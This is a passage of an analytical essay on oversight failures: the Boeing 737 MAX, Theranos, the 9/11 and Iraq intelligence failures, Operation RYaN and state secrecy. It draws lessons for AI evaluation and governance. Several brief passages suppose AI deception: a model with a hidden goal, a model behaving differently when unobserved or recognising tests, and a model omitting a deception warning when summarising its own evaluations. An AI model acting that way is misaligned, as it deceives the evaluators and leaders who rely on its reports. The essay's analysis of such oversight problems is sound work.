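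The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. MCAS read one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. The pilots could reverse this with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later. A single broken sensor could therefore make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

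This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had struggled with the same fault and survived, but their written report left out important details. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed, killing 157 people, after a false sensor reading set off MCAS.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several warnings inside the company. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the tail moved without a command, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in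 an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing did not redesign it to use both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked his superiors to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning was about the quality of the aircraft, not MCAS, but managers responded similarly and production continued.

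The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new aircraft, relied on Boeing for much of the work. Under a long-standing system, the FAA lets certain company employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegation makes sense because the engineers who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. But these employees represented the FAA while working for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

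Boeing also wanted to avoid expensive training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and they decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. In March 2016 the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and made it up to four times as powerful. Forkner discovered the low-speed change in a simulator that November and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not tell the FAA officials who set pilot training. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never properly told him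 about the change.

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and began to revise it. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle became too steep, and pilots had to train in simulators.

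Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. That May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and prosecutors later offered a new agreement that required no plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the criminal case at the prosecutors' request, although he wrote that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough. The dismissal left Boeing with no criminal conviction over the crashes at the start of 2026, and victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

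A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA and forbids them to put undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build, and it raised that limit to 42 a month in October 2025. The FAA still delegates some of its work to Boeing, but under closer supervision. Shortly before raising the limit, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for individual new aircraft, in alternate weeks with government inspectors.

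### Theranos

Unlike Boeing, Theranos sold a technology that largely did not work. Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company in California in 2003 and claimed that its technology could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014. By then its own device, the Edison, handled only about a dozen of the tests Theranos offered. Staff ran the others on ordinary commercial machines, sometimes diluting the tiny samples first, which made the results less reliable.

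John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, kept engineers and chemists working on the same device from freely sharing information, supposedly to protect trade secrets. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and managers monitored their email. The board included two former secretaries of state but few people who could judge a blood test. When a state inspector visited in 2013, Theranos showed her the laboratory with commercial machines and kept her away from the one with the Edisons.

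Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates, worked with the Edisons. Cheung saw the machines fail quality checks and saw colleagues discard inconvenient readings as outliers. Outside assessors sent Theranos samples used to compare laboratories' accuracy. Shultz noticed that the Edisons and the commercial machines gave different results on these samples, and that the company submitted the results from the commercial machines. He asked a New York regulator about the practice under a false name, and an official told him it sounded like cheating. In April 2014 he wrote to Holmes. Balwani sent back an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, sat on the board and believed Holmes over his grandson.

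Shultz and Cheung both later spoke to Carreyrou. In 2015 Theranos's lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. A stranger delivered a lawyer's letter to Cheung at an address that almost nobody knew. In September 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal regulator of clinical laboratories, and inspectors arrived that month.

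Carreyrou published his first article in October. Holmes had asked Rupert Murdoch to stop the story. Murdoch controlled the newspaper's parent company and had invested about $125 million in Theranos, but he replied that he trusted his editors. In January 2016 the regulator reported that conditions at the California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's licence. Theranos voided all of the Edison's results from 2014 and 2015. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

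### Three motives and three corrections

NASA's managers wanted to keep to a launch schedule, and Thiokol's wanted to keep their customer. Boeing wanted an aircraft that could compete with Airbus's without requiring expensive pilot training. Holmes and Balwani were protecting a fraud. These motives call for different remedies. If NASA had given its safety staff independent funding and authority, they might have stopped the agency from gradually coming to accept burned seals. Better internal reporting would have done little at Theranos, where the leaders already knew that the devices were unreliable and used the reports to identify critics.

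NASA stopped flying with the faulty joint more than eight years after the 1977 test, and the MAX was grounded more than six years after Boeing's simulator result. Theranos lost its licence about 27 months after Shultz's email to Holmes. The first two corrections followed deaths that nobody could miss. At Theranos, former employees, a journalist and a regulator exposed the problem without such a disaster.

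Millions watched Challenger's destruction on television, so nobody could have hidden it. NASA would probably have found the failed joint by itself, but an internal inquiry might well have stopped at the technical cause, the rubber seal. The commission could question officials in public. NASA's critics could also be heard through the press, and the *New York Times* had already published earlier warnings from the agency's files. When Thiokol moved Boisjoly and McDonald to lesser duties after their testimony, members of Congress threatened its contracts. The company then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

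Boeing was already changing MCAS before the second crash, so the software would probably have improved even without an independent press or foreign regulators, but the MAX would have flown in the meantime. The grounding also gave investigators time to find other faults, including one in the flight-control computer. Without outsiders, Holmes could probably have continued at Theranos until the money ran out. She had already persuaded her board and silenced most of her staff. Wrong blood tests harm one patient at a time, and a patient who gets worse may never suspect the laboratory.

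A hidden goal in an AI model could go unnoticed in the same way. A developer could also show inspectors one system and use another, as Theranos did. If whoever controlled the developer also owned the press and appointed the regulator, an employee in Cheung's position would have no independent regulator or newspaper to write to.

### Competition as a cause of silence

Boeing's history is evidence against relying on rival companies to keep AI developers honest. Airbus's success gave Boeing a reason to hurry, and competition for airline customers gave it a reason to play down MCAS. The airlines also wanted less training, so they had little reason to ask why the new aircraft required no simulator training. Airbus knew how to build flight-control software, but it had no access to Boeing's designs and did not expose the fault. AI developers may likewise hide problems because a rival is about to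 release a model, and customers who want cheap, capable models may not press them for details.

The pressure might have remained even without the rival. NASA, like the designers of Chernobyl's reactor, had no direct competitor, yet its managers still expected engineers to justify delays. The agency had promised frequent flights to Congress, which funded it. At Thiokol, competition may even have helped Boisjoly a little, since he could tell his managers that they might lose the contract if they ignored the seals.

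Rivals can also provide evidence if they can get it. Richard Fuisz, an inventor whom Theranos had sued over a patent, heard about problems inside the company and alerted a pathologist and blogger, who contacted Carreyrou. Fuisz had a grudge, but Carreyrou could check his claims against employees' accounts. A rival AI developer's accusation would need similar checking, and would be most useful if the rival had tested the model or hired someone who had worked on it.

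Regulators can reduce the penalty for honesty by applying one rule to every competitor. If the FAA had required simulator training for every substantially modified airliner, Boeing would have gained nothing by describing MCAS as an old system. The 737 MAX also shows the value of several regulators, since China and Europe could close their airspace to the plane without asking Boeing or the FAA. A government can similarly ban a foreign AI model from its market, but it has no equivalent power over a model that a developer or another government uses only on its own computers.

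## Iraq, 11 September and Operation RYaN: intelligence that failed its leaders

Governments pay intelligence agencies to find out what leaders do not know, including what they would rather not hear. Agencies have no product to sell, but they work in secret, so few outsiders can correct them. In 2001 the CIA and the FBI together knew enough to search for two of the 11 September hijackers, but did not combine what they knew until late August. In 2002 American agencies told Congress that Iraq had weapons it did not have. In the early 1980s KGB officers reported to Moscow signs of a nuclear attack that they themselves did not believe was coming.

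### Two hijackers in San Diego

*Compartmentalization* means giving people only the information they need for their own tasks. This limits what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but it can also leave someone holding a piece of evidence without knowing why it matters.

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The staff of the joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees found that US intelligence had known of both men, and of Hazmi's brother Salem, before the attacks.

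In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and, while he was on his way there, obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a US visa. An FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI about the visa. A CIA officer told him to hold the message, and it was never sent, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Two September 11 Hijackers*. The CIA told its stations that the FBI already had the details, but the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had sent them to the FBI.

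The two men flew to Los Angeles on 15 January, and in March the CIA learned that Hazmi had. They settled in San Diego under their real names and rented rooms from an FBI informant, who mentioned them to his FBI contact only by their first names. The CIA's inspector general later counted 50 to 60 employees who had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. Yet until August 2001, nobody put either man on the watchlist that would have alerted border officials.

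The 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that nobody was in charge of the whole case, so nobody could gather what each agency knew and assign the next task. It described four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both might have renewed the search. On 11 June, for example, analysts from both agencies showed photographs of the Malaysian meeting to FBI agents who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

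In August an FBI officer working at the CIA reread the old cables, discovered that both men had entered the country and had them put on the watchlist. One of the Cole investigators asked to join the search. FBI headquarters refused because of "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The Commission found that headquarters had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed the investigator to help. The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to finish it. He had not found either man by 11 September.

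Access was only part of the problem, since many CIA staff read the cables and each could assume that somebody else had passed the information on. The FBI also had trouble finding information in its own files. Salon (2004) reported that the Commission's staff thought the FBI lacked an adequate ability "to know what it knew". There was also little pressure from outside. The Commission could not find any major national poll that asked Americans about terrorism in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

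Even so, the Commission did not claim that better sharing would have prevented the attacks. The FBI might have found the two men and learned nothing from them, or al-Qaeda might have replaced them.

### Weak evidence in separate hands

The teams that evaluate an AI model can end up in the same position. One team may test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and another may test whether it behaves differently when it seems unobserved. A third may read logs of the model's work inside the company, and a fourth may handle customers' complaints.

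Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden goal. (The figures are invented.) Each team then sees one odd result that is five times as likely if the goal exists as if it doesn't. Taken alone, such a result raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%. If the company's rule is to alert the chief executive at 20%, no team alerts him. Someone who saw all four results would calculate

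5⁴ : 99 = 625 : 99, or about 86%.

The calculation assumes that the four results are independent apart from the hidden goal. If a single harmless quirk produced all of them, they would count as roughly one result, and 5% would be about right. A team that can't see the other teams' results can't tell which situation it is in.

A controller who fears leaks or foreign spies has an ordinary reason to keep these teams apart. Being able to read every report himself might not protect him, because he would have to recognise the pattern among hundreds that nobody had marked as urgent.

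### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

*Politicization* means shaping analysis to fit what decision-makers want to conclude. On 26 August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said in a speech that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Senators then asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, before they voted on war. Such estimates often take months, but the agencies produced this one in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led team searched Iraq for more than a year. It found no stockpiles and determined that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

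Some of the nuclear evidence came from aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. As Slate recounts, analysts at the Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, disagreed. They thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges but well suited to artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them, and also doubted that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme at all. The Energy Department accepted that it was, because of other evidence.

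Agencies that disagree with an estimate can record their dissent in a footnote. The State Department's main dissent had its own box, but its opinion that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary. In a public version that October, the CIA wrote that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not say that these included the government's centrifuge experts.

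The claim about biological weapons depended mostly on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, whom the Americans knew as "Curveball" and who said he had worked on mobile germ-weapon laboratories. German intelligence passed on his reports but did not let the CIA question him. An American doctor, who had met him once, raised doubts shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations in February 2003. A CIA official replied by email that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

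### Pressure or shared assumptions

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It blamed "groupthink", saying that analysts had assumed Iraq had the weapons and so read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts. Three Democratic members disagreed about the pressure on analysts, citing the CIA's ombudsman, who had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

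A commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb came to a similar conclusion in March 2005. It thought analysts had reasonably started by assuming the worst about Saddam Hussein. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, their mistake was to turn this hypothesis into a premise they no longer examined. The New York Sun's editorial *The Robb-Silberman Report* took the findings as proof that poor methods, not a president rushing to war, had caused the errors.

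The commission was less categorical than that. Every analyst it asked denied that political pressure had changed a judgement, but the commission added that they had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism (The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes the beginning of this passage). Its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted the report's account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball's reliability. This happened after the invasion, so it cannot explain the 2002 estimate, but it suggests how the CIA treated people who wanted to correct an estimate.

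In Britain, a review by the former civil servant Lord Butler found in July 2004 that officials had not deliberately distorted the intelligence. But it criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for making the evidence seem fuller and firmer than it was. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on chemical and biological weapons, had objected in writing to the dossier's certainty. His superiors told him that a secret report, which he was not allowed to see, resolved his doubts. Britain's foreign intelligence service withdrew that report as unreliable in July 2003. Butler thought the experts should have seen it. Keeping it from them had helped to defeat an objection that was correct.

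Paul Pillar, who had been responsible for intelligence on the Middle East and South Asia, argued in an interview reported in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran* that the American inquiries had missed politicization because it was subtle. In his account, analysts knew which conclusions would be welcome, so nobody had to threaten them. This is close to the flattery in Prendergast's model, and an analyst affected by it could honestly deny being pressured.

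In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave more weight to shared assumptions than to political pressure. French and German intelligence services also believed that Iraq had some of these weapons, although their governments opposed the war. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services exchanged reports and Curveball was a German source. But American analysts had also held similar beliefs under President Clinton. Political pressure therefore explains little about why they believed in the weapons, but more about why they stated the belief so confidently and why the agencies did not reopen the question in early 2003.

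UN nuclear inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could check the American claims by visiting the sites. On 7 March 2003 their head reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The people with the authority to act on these corrections did not believe the inspectors, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

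### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA, describes the collection programme that followed, called RYaN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November.

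Moscow wanted reports on unusually full government car parks, blood drives, museum closures and the mass slaughter of livestock. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, most officers at the London station had grown sceptical by 1984 but still forwarded any "evidence" they could find. In March that year they sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". They also reported a local appeal for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting. Reports usually reached Moscow without context or named sources, so readers couldn't tell a secret document from a newspaper cutting. The board described a cycle in which the leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which made them more anxious.

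Officers who are asked to look for a long list of warning signs will almost certainly find some. The final list, which the KGB and its allies agreed on in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons. A station that reported every two weeks would then find about 15 each time (292 × 0.05 ≈ 14.6), even in complete peace. Moscow can interpret that count only if it also knows how many to expect in an ordinary fortnight, and officers have little reason to report that nothing has changed.

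The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. According to the board, it combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The board suspected the model appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had tied military plans to the score, and it could not tell how much the model influenced decisions.

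### How close it came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The board thought he had acted on instinct, since nobody had told him that the Soviet leadership might really fear an attack.

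In two estimates in 1984, US intelligence agencies dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The State Department then asked for a version to share with NATO allies. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, note that the sanitised text left out every mention of Able Archer, the exercise that had prompted the estimate. The American agencies had also failed to combine their evidence. In 1983 and 1984, the FBI noticed Czechoslovak agents searching hard for signs of war preparations, but this information never reached the analysts who wrote the estimates.

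Perroots complained about this in a letter shortly before he retired in 1989, which prompted the board's review. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. The public could not read the review until 2015, after a private archive had spent 12 years trying to get it released.

Several historians think the danger was much smaller. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles draws on East German, Czechoslovak and other Eastern archives to argue that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told an East German colleague that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. In 1981 Andropov had told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles also points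 out that much of the case for a near-war comes from one person, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

However, the National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents, including an Andropov speech from the Ukrainian KGB's files, that show senior officials worried to varying degrees about a Western first strike. These documents do not refute Miles, because officials can fear an attack in general without believing that a particular exercise is the start of one.

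His evidence makes it unlikely that RYaN nearly started a war in 1983. It casts much less doubt on the story of the London officers, which dates mostly from the following spring. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time", but his service kept collecting intelligence for it. The programme lasted until late 1991.

### When a leader has already announced the answer

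Suppose the head of a company or government announces that a new AI system is safe, and then asks for a safety assessment. The order was the same with Iraq, where Cheney's speech came about five weeks before the estimate. Evaluators who found the system unsafe would have to contradict their leader's public statement, and they might reasonably demand stronger proof of bad news than of good. If the leader instead announced that foreign agents had sabotaged the AI, he could expect a stream of evidence for sabotage, as Moscow received evidence of an attack.

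Summaries can then remove any remaining doubts. A 90-page evaluation might include a warning, from the only team that studies deception, that the model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. The five-page version might read "most teams found no serious problem". That would be accurate, but it would treat the specialists as just one team among many, as the CIA did with the centrifuge experts. Many companies now use AI models to condense long documents, and if a developer let the model under test summarise its own evaluations, the model could also leave out the warning.

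The advisory board's suggestion that intelligence analysts set out each serious possibility, its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it would help here. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that a system is safe, and that holding back a safe system does 1 unit of harm while releasing a misaligned one does 50. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from delay and 0.1 × 50 = 5 from release. A leader told only that the system is probably safe would not learn that delay has the lower expected harm.

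### What governments changed, and whether it helped

After the attacks of 2001, Congress and the courts removed most of the legal barriers between intelligence and criminal investigations. A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and a centre where analysts from different agencies could work on terrorism together. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office removed the sharing of terrorism information from its list of high-risk government problems.

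Sharing intelligence did not ensure that anyone would connect related reports. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and the agencies also had reports of a plot in Yemen involving a Nigerian. The White House's review found that analysts had access to this information but had not connected it. They were searching much larger collections of reports than in 2001, and again nobody was clearly responsible for following up this lead.

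The 2004 law also required agencies to make more use of *red teams*, groups whose job is to attack the prevailing view. Before American forces raided Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011, a red team reviewed the evidence that he lived there. Some of its members put the probability as low as 40%, while some CIA analysts put it at 95%. President Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. One success cannot show which estimate was better, but Obama knew when he made the decision that his advisers disagreed.

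Experiments give red teams and similar methods mixed support. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues tested a popular technique in which analysts list competing hypotheses and score the evidence against each. Analysts trained in it were slightly less accurate than those who used no set method. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%. For an AI developer, this suggests asking several evaluators for separate estimates and combining them, which doesn't require anyone to play the critic.

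Agencies now state how confident they are in a judgement and explain important disagreements more clearly. In November 2007 they concluded that Iran had halted its work on designing nuclear weapons in 2003, which undercut the administration's warnings. Analysts were evidently willing to contradict their leaders by then, though the humiliation over Iraq may have emboldened them more than any rule about format did.

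The State Department's intelligence bureau put its dissent on Iraq in writing. This did not prevent the war, but it let investigators see within two years who had been right and on what evidence. Such a record is useful only if someone other than the leader can eventually read it. A controller who deleted the dissents, or classified them indefinitely, would remove most of their value.

### The leaks

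In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of secret documents. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, which she could access because the government had opened the State Department's database to many more users after 2001. After the leak, the State Department cut off the military network's access to its cables. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, turned out to have posted secret reports on the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. He had access to the reports because he worked on the network, not because his job was to assess them.

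Manning's documents also revealed civilian deaths in Iraq that the military had not disclosed, so some leaked information helps outsiders correct their governments. But after a leak, agencies tend to restrict access again, which also shuts out analysts who might have recognised a name in someone else's cable.

An AI developer has a somewhat easier choice, because it can share some information widely and restrict the rest. Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model, so few people should be able to copy them. A two-page account of the model's odd behaviour is far less useful to a thief, so every evaluation team could read it. The exceptions are findings that explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. These findings are dangerous to leak, but they are also among those that other testers most need to see.

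## State secrecy: from an air crash in 1948 to classified AI projects

Before 11 September 2001, secrecy helped keep American agencies from seeing each other's evidence. It can also keep evidence from courts, newspapers and people harmed by a fault. *Classification* is the legal restriction of information on national-security grounds, backed by criminal penalties. The main American precedent on withholding secrets from a court arose from an air crash in 1948.

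On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on a US Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

### The accident report

*The State Secrets Privilege* (Fisher 2007) shows that the government at first relied on a statute about keeping official records and on the hearsay rules, and did not claim that the report contained military secrets. In August 1950 it produced a statement from Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter that the aircraft had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The trial judge ordered the government to show the report to him alone, so he could decide whether it held any secrets. When the government refused, he treated negligence as proven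 and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court upheld his decision and warned that officials might go on to withhold records merely because they were embarrassing.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three and recognised the *state secrets privilege*, the government's right to withhold evidence that would endanger national security. Under Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe. But if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need, and the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private.

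The justices had not read the report. They reasoned that a report on the crash of a plane carrying secret equipment might well mention the equipment. Fisher objects that a judge who can't see the document has to rely on the word of the party that wants to withhold it.

The widows settled for $170,000. The Air Force declassified the accident report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*. In February 2000 Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, typed "B-29" and "accident" into a search engine and found a hobbyist who sold old military accident reports. The report she bought mentioned secret equipment but did not describe it. It did reveal that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields to the engines or briefed the civilians on parachutes and emergency exits. It also showed that the government had falsely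 answered no when the widows asked whether it had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and fires.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. Writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Herring v. United States*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005) rejected the claim. He thought that Finletter's statement could reasonably be read to cover the workings of the B-29, not just the equipment. The accident report also named the squadron in charge of the project and gave the altitude the aircraft had to reach, and he doubted that anyone could tell fifty years later what would have interested a Soviet spy. The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States* adds that the government had offered the widows interviews with the surviving crew. These are reasonable arguments against a finding of fraud, but they don't explain why a judge could not safely have read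 the report.

The Air Force could still learn from its own investigation, but outsiders could not check whether it had. The Los Angeles Times' *Government's Ugly Secret* says the report exposed a failure to make needed repairs to the B-29 fleet, which other crews were flying. It took the families 51 years and a chance search to learn what investigators had known soon after the crash.

A person harmed by a secret military AI system would probably have even less evidence. Survivors of an air crash can describe a burning engine. But evidence of why a model chose the wrong target would mostly be in its logs, its test results and the model itself, and the government could try to withhold all three.

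### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people handling it. During the Second World War, the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, and most of its workers did not know why. The Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) records that a chemist there had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of prison.

Los Alamos, where physicists were designing the bomb, depended on Oak Ridge's measurements, which kept coming out wrong. According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting Oak Ridge to find out why, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much.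 But water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

Feynman then inspected the plant and found further hazards, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of a wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

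Feynman was a practised storyteller and is the hero of this story, although he credits Segrè with noticing the danger first. He also describes young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them about the bomb. Part of that gain came from running several problems at once, but the technicians invented some of the new methods themselves.

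A classified AI project could easily create a similar blind spot. A contractor assigned to mark factual errors in a model's logs may skip the line where the model wrote that it was probably being tested, if nobody has explained to him why it matters whether a model can recognise a test.

### Who may classify, and what follows

Most American classification rules come from presidential orders rather than laws passed by Congress. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels based on how much disclosure could harm national security: damage for "confidential" information, serious damage for "secret" information and exceptionally grave damage for "top secret" information. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate may classify new information. Far more people classify documents by copying the markings from older ones. The order covers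 only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it normally doesn't cover a company's private AI research unless the company does the work for the government.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because only people who already have access to the information could notice a violation.

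To get access to classified information, a person needs a clearance, must sign a lifelong promise of secrecy, and must have a "need to know" the information for their work. An agency can withdraw a clearance, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the reasons. Losing a clearance usually means losing the job. Former intelligence officers must submit manuscripts for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without permission, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets.

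The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give defence secrets to people who are not entitled to them, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts do not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public.

The rule for nuclear information is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the government decides otherwise. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

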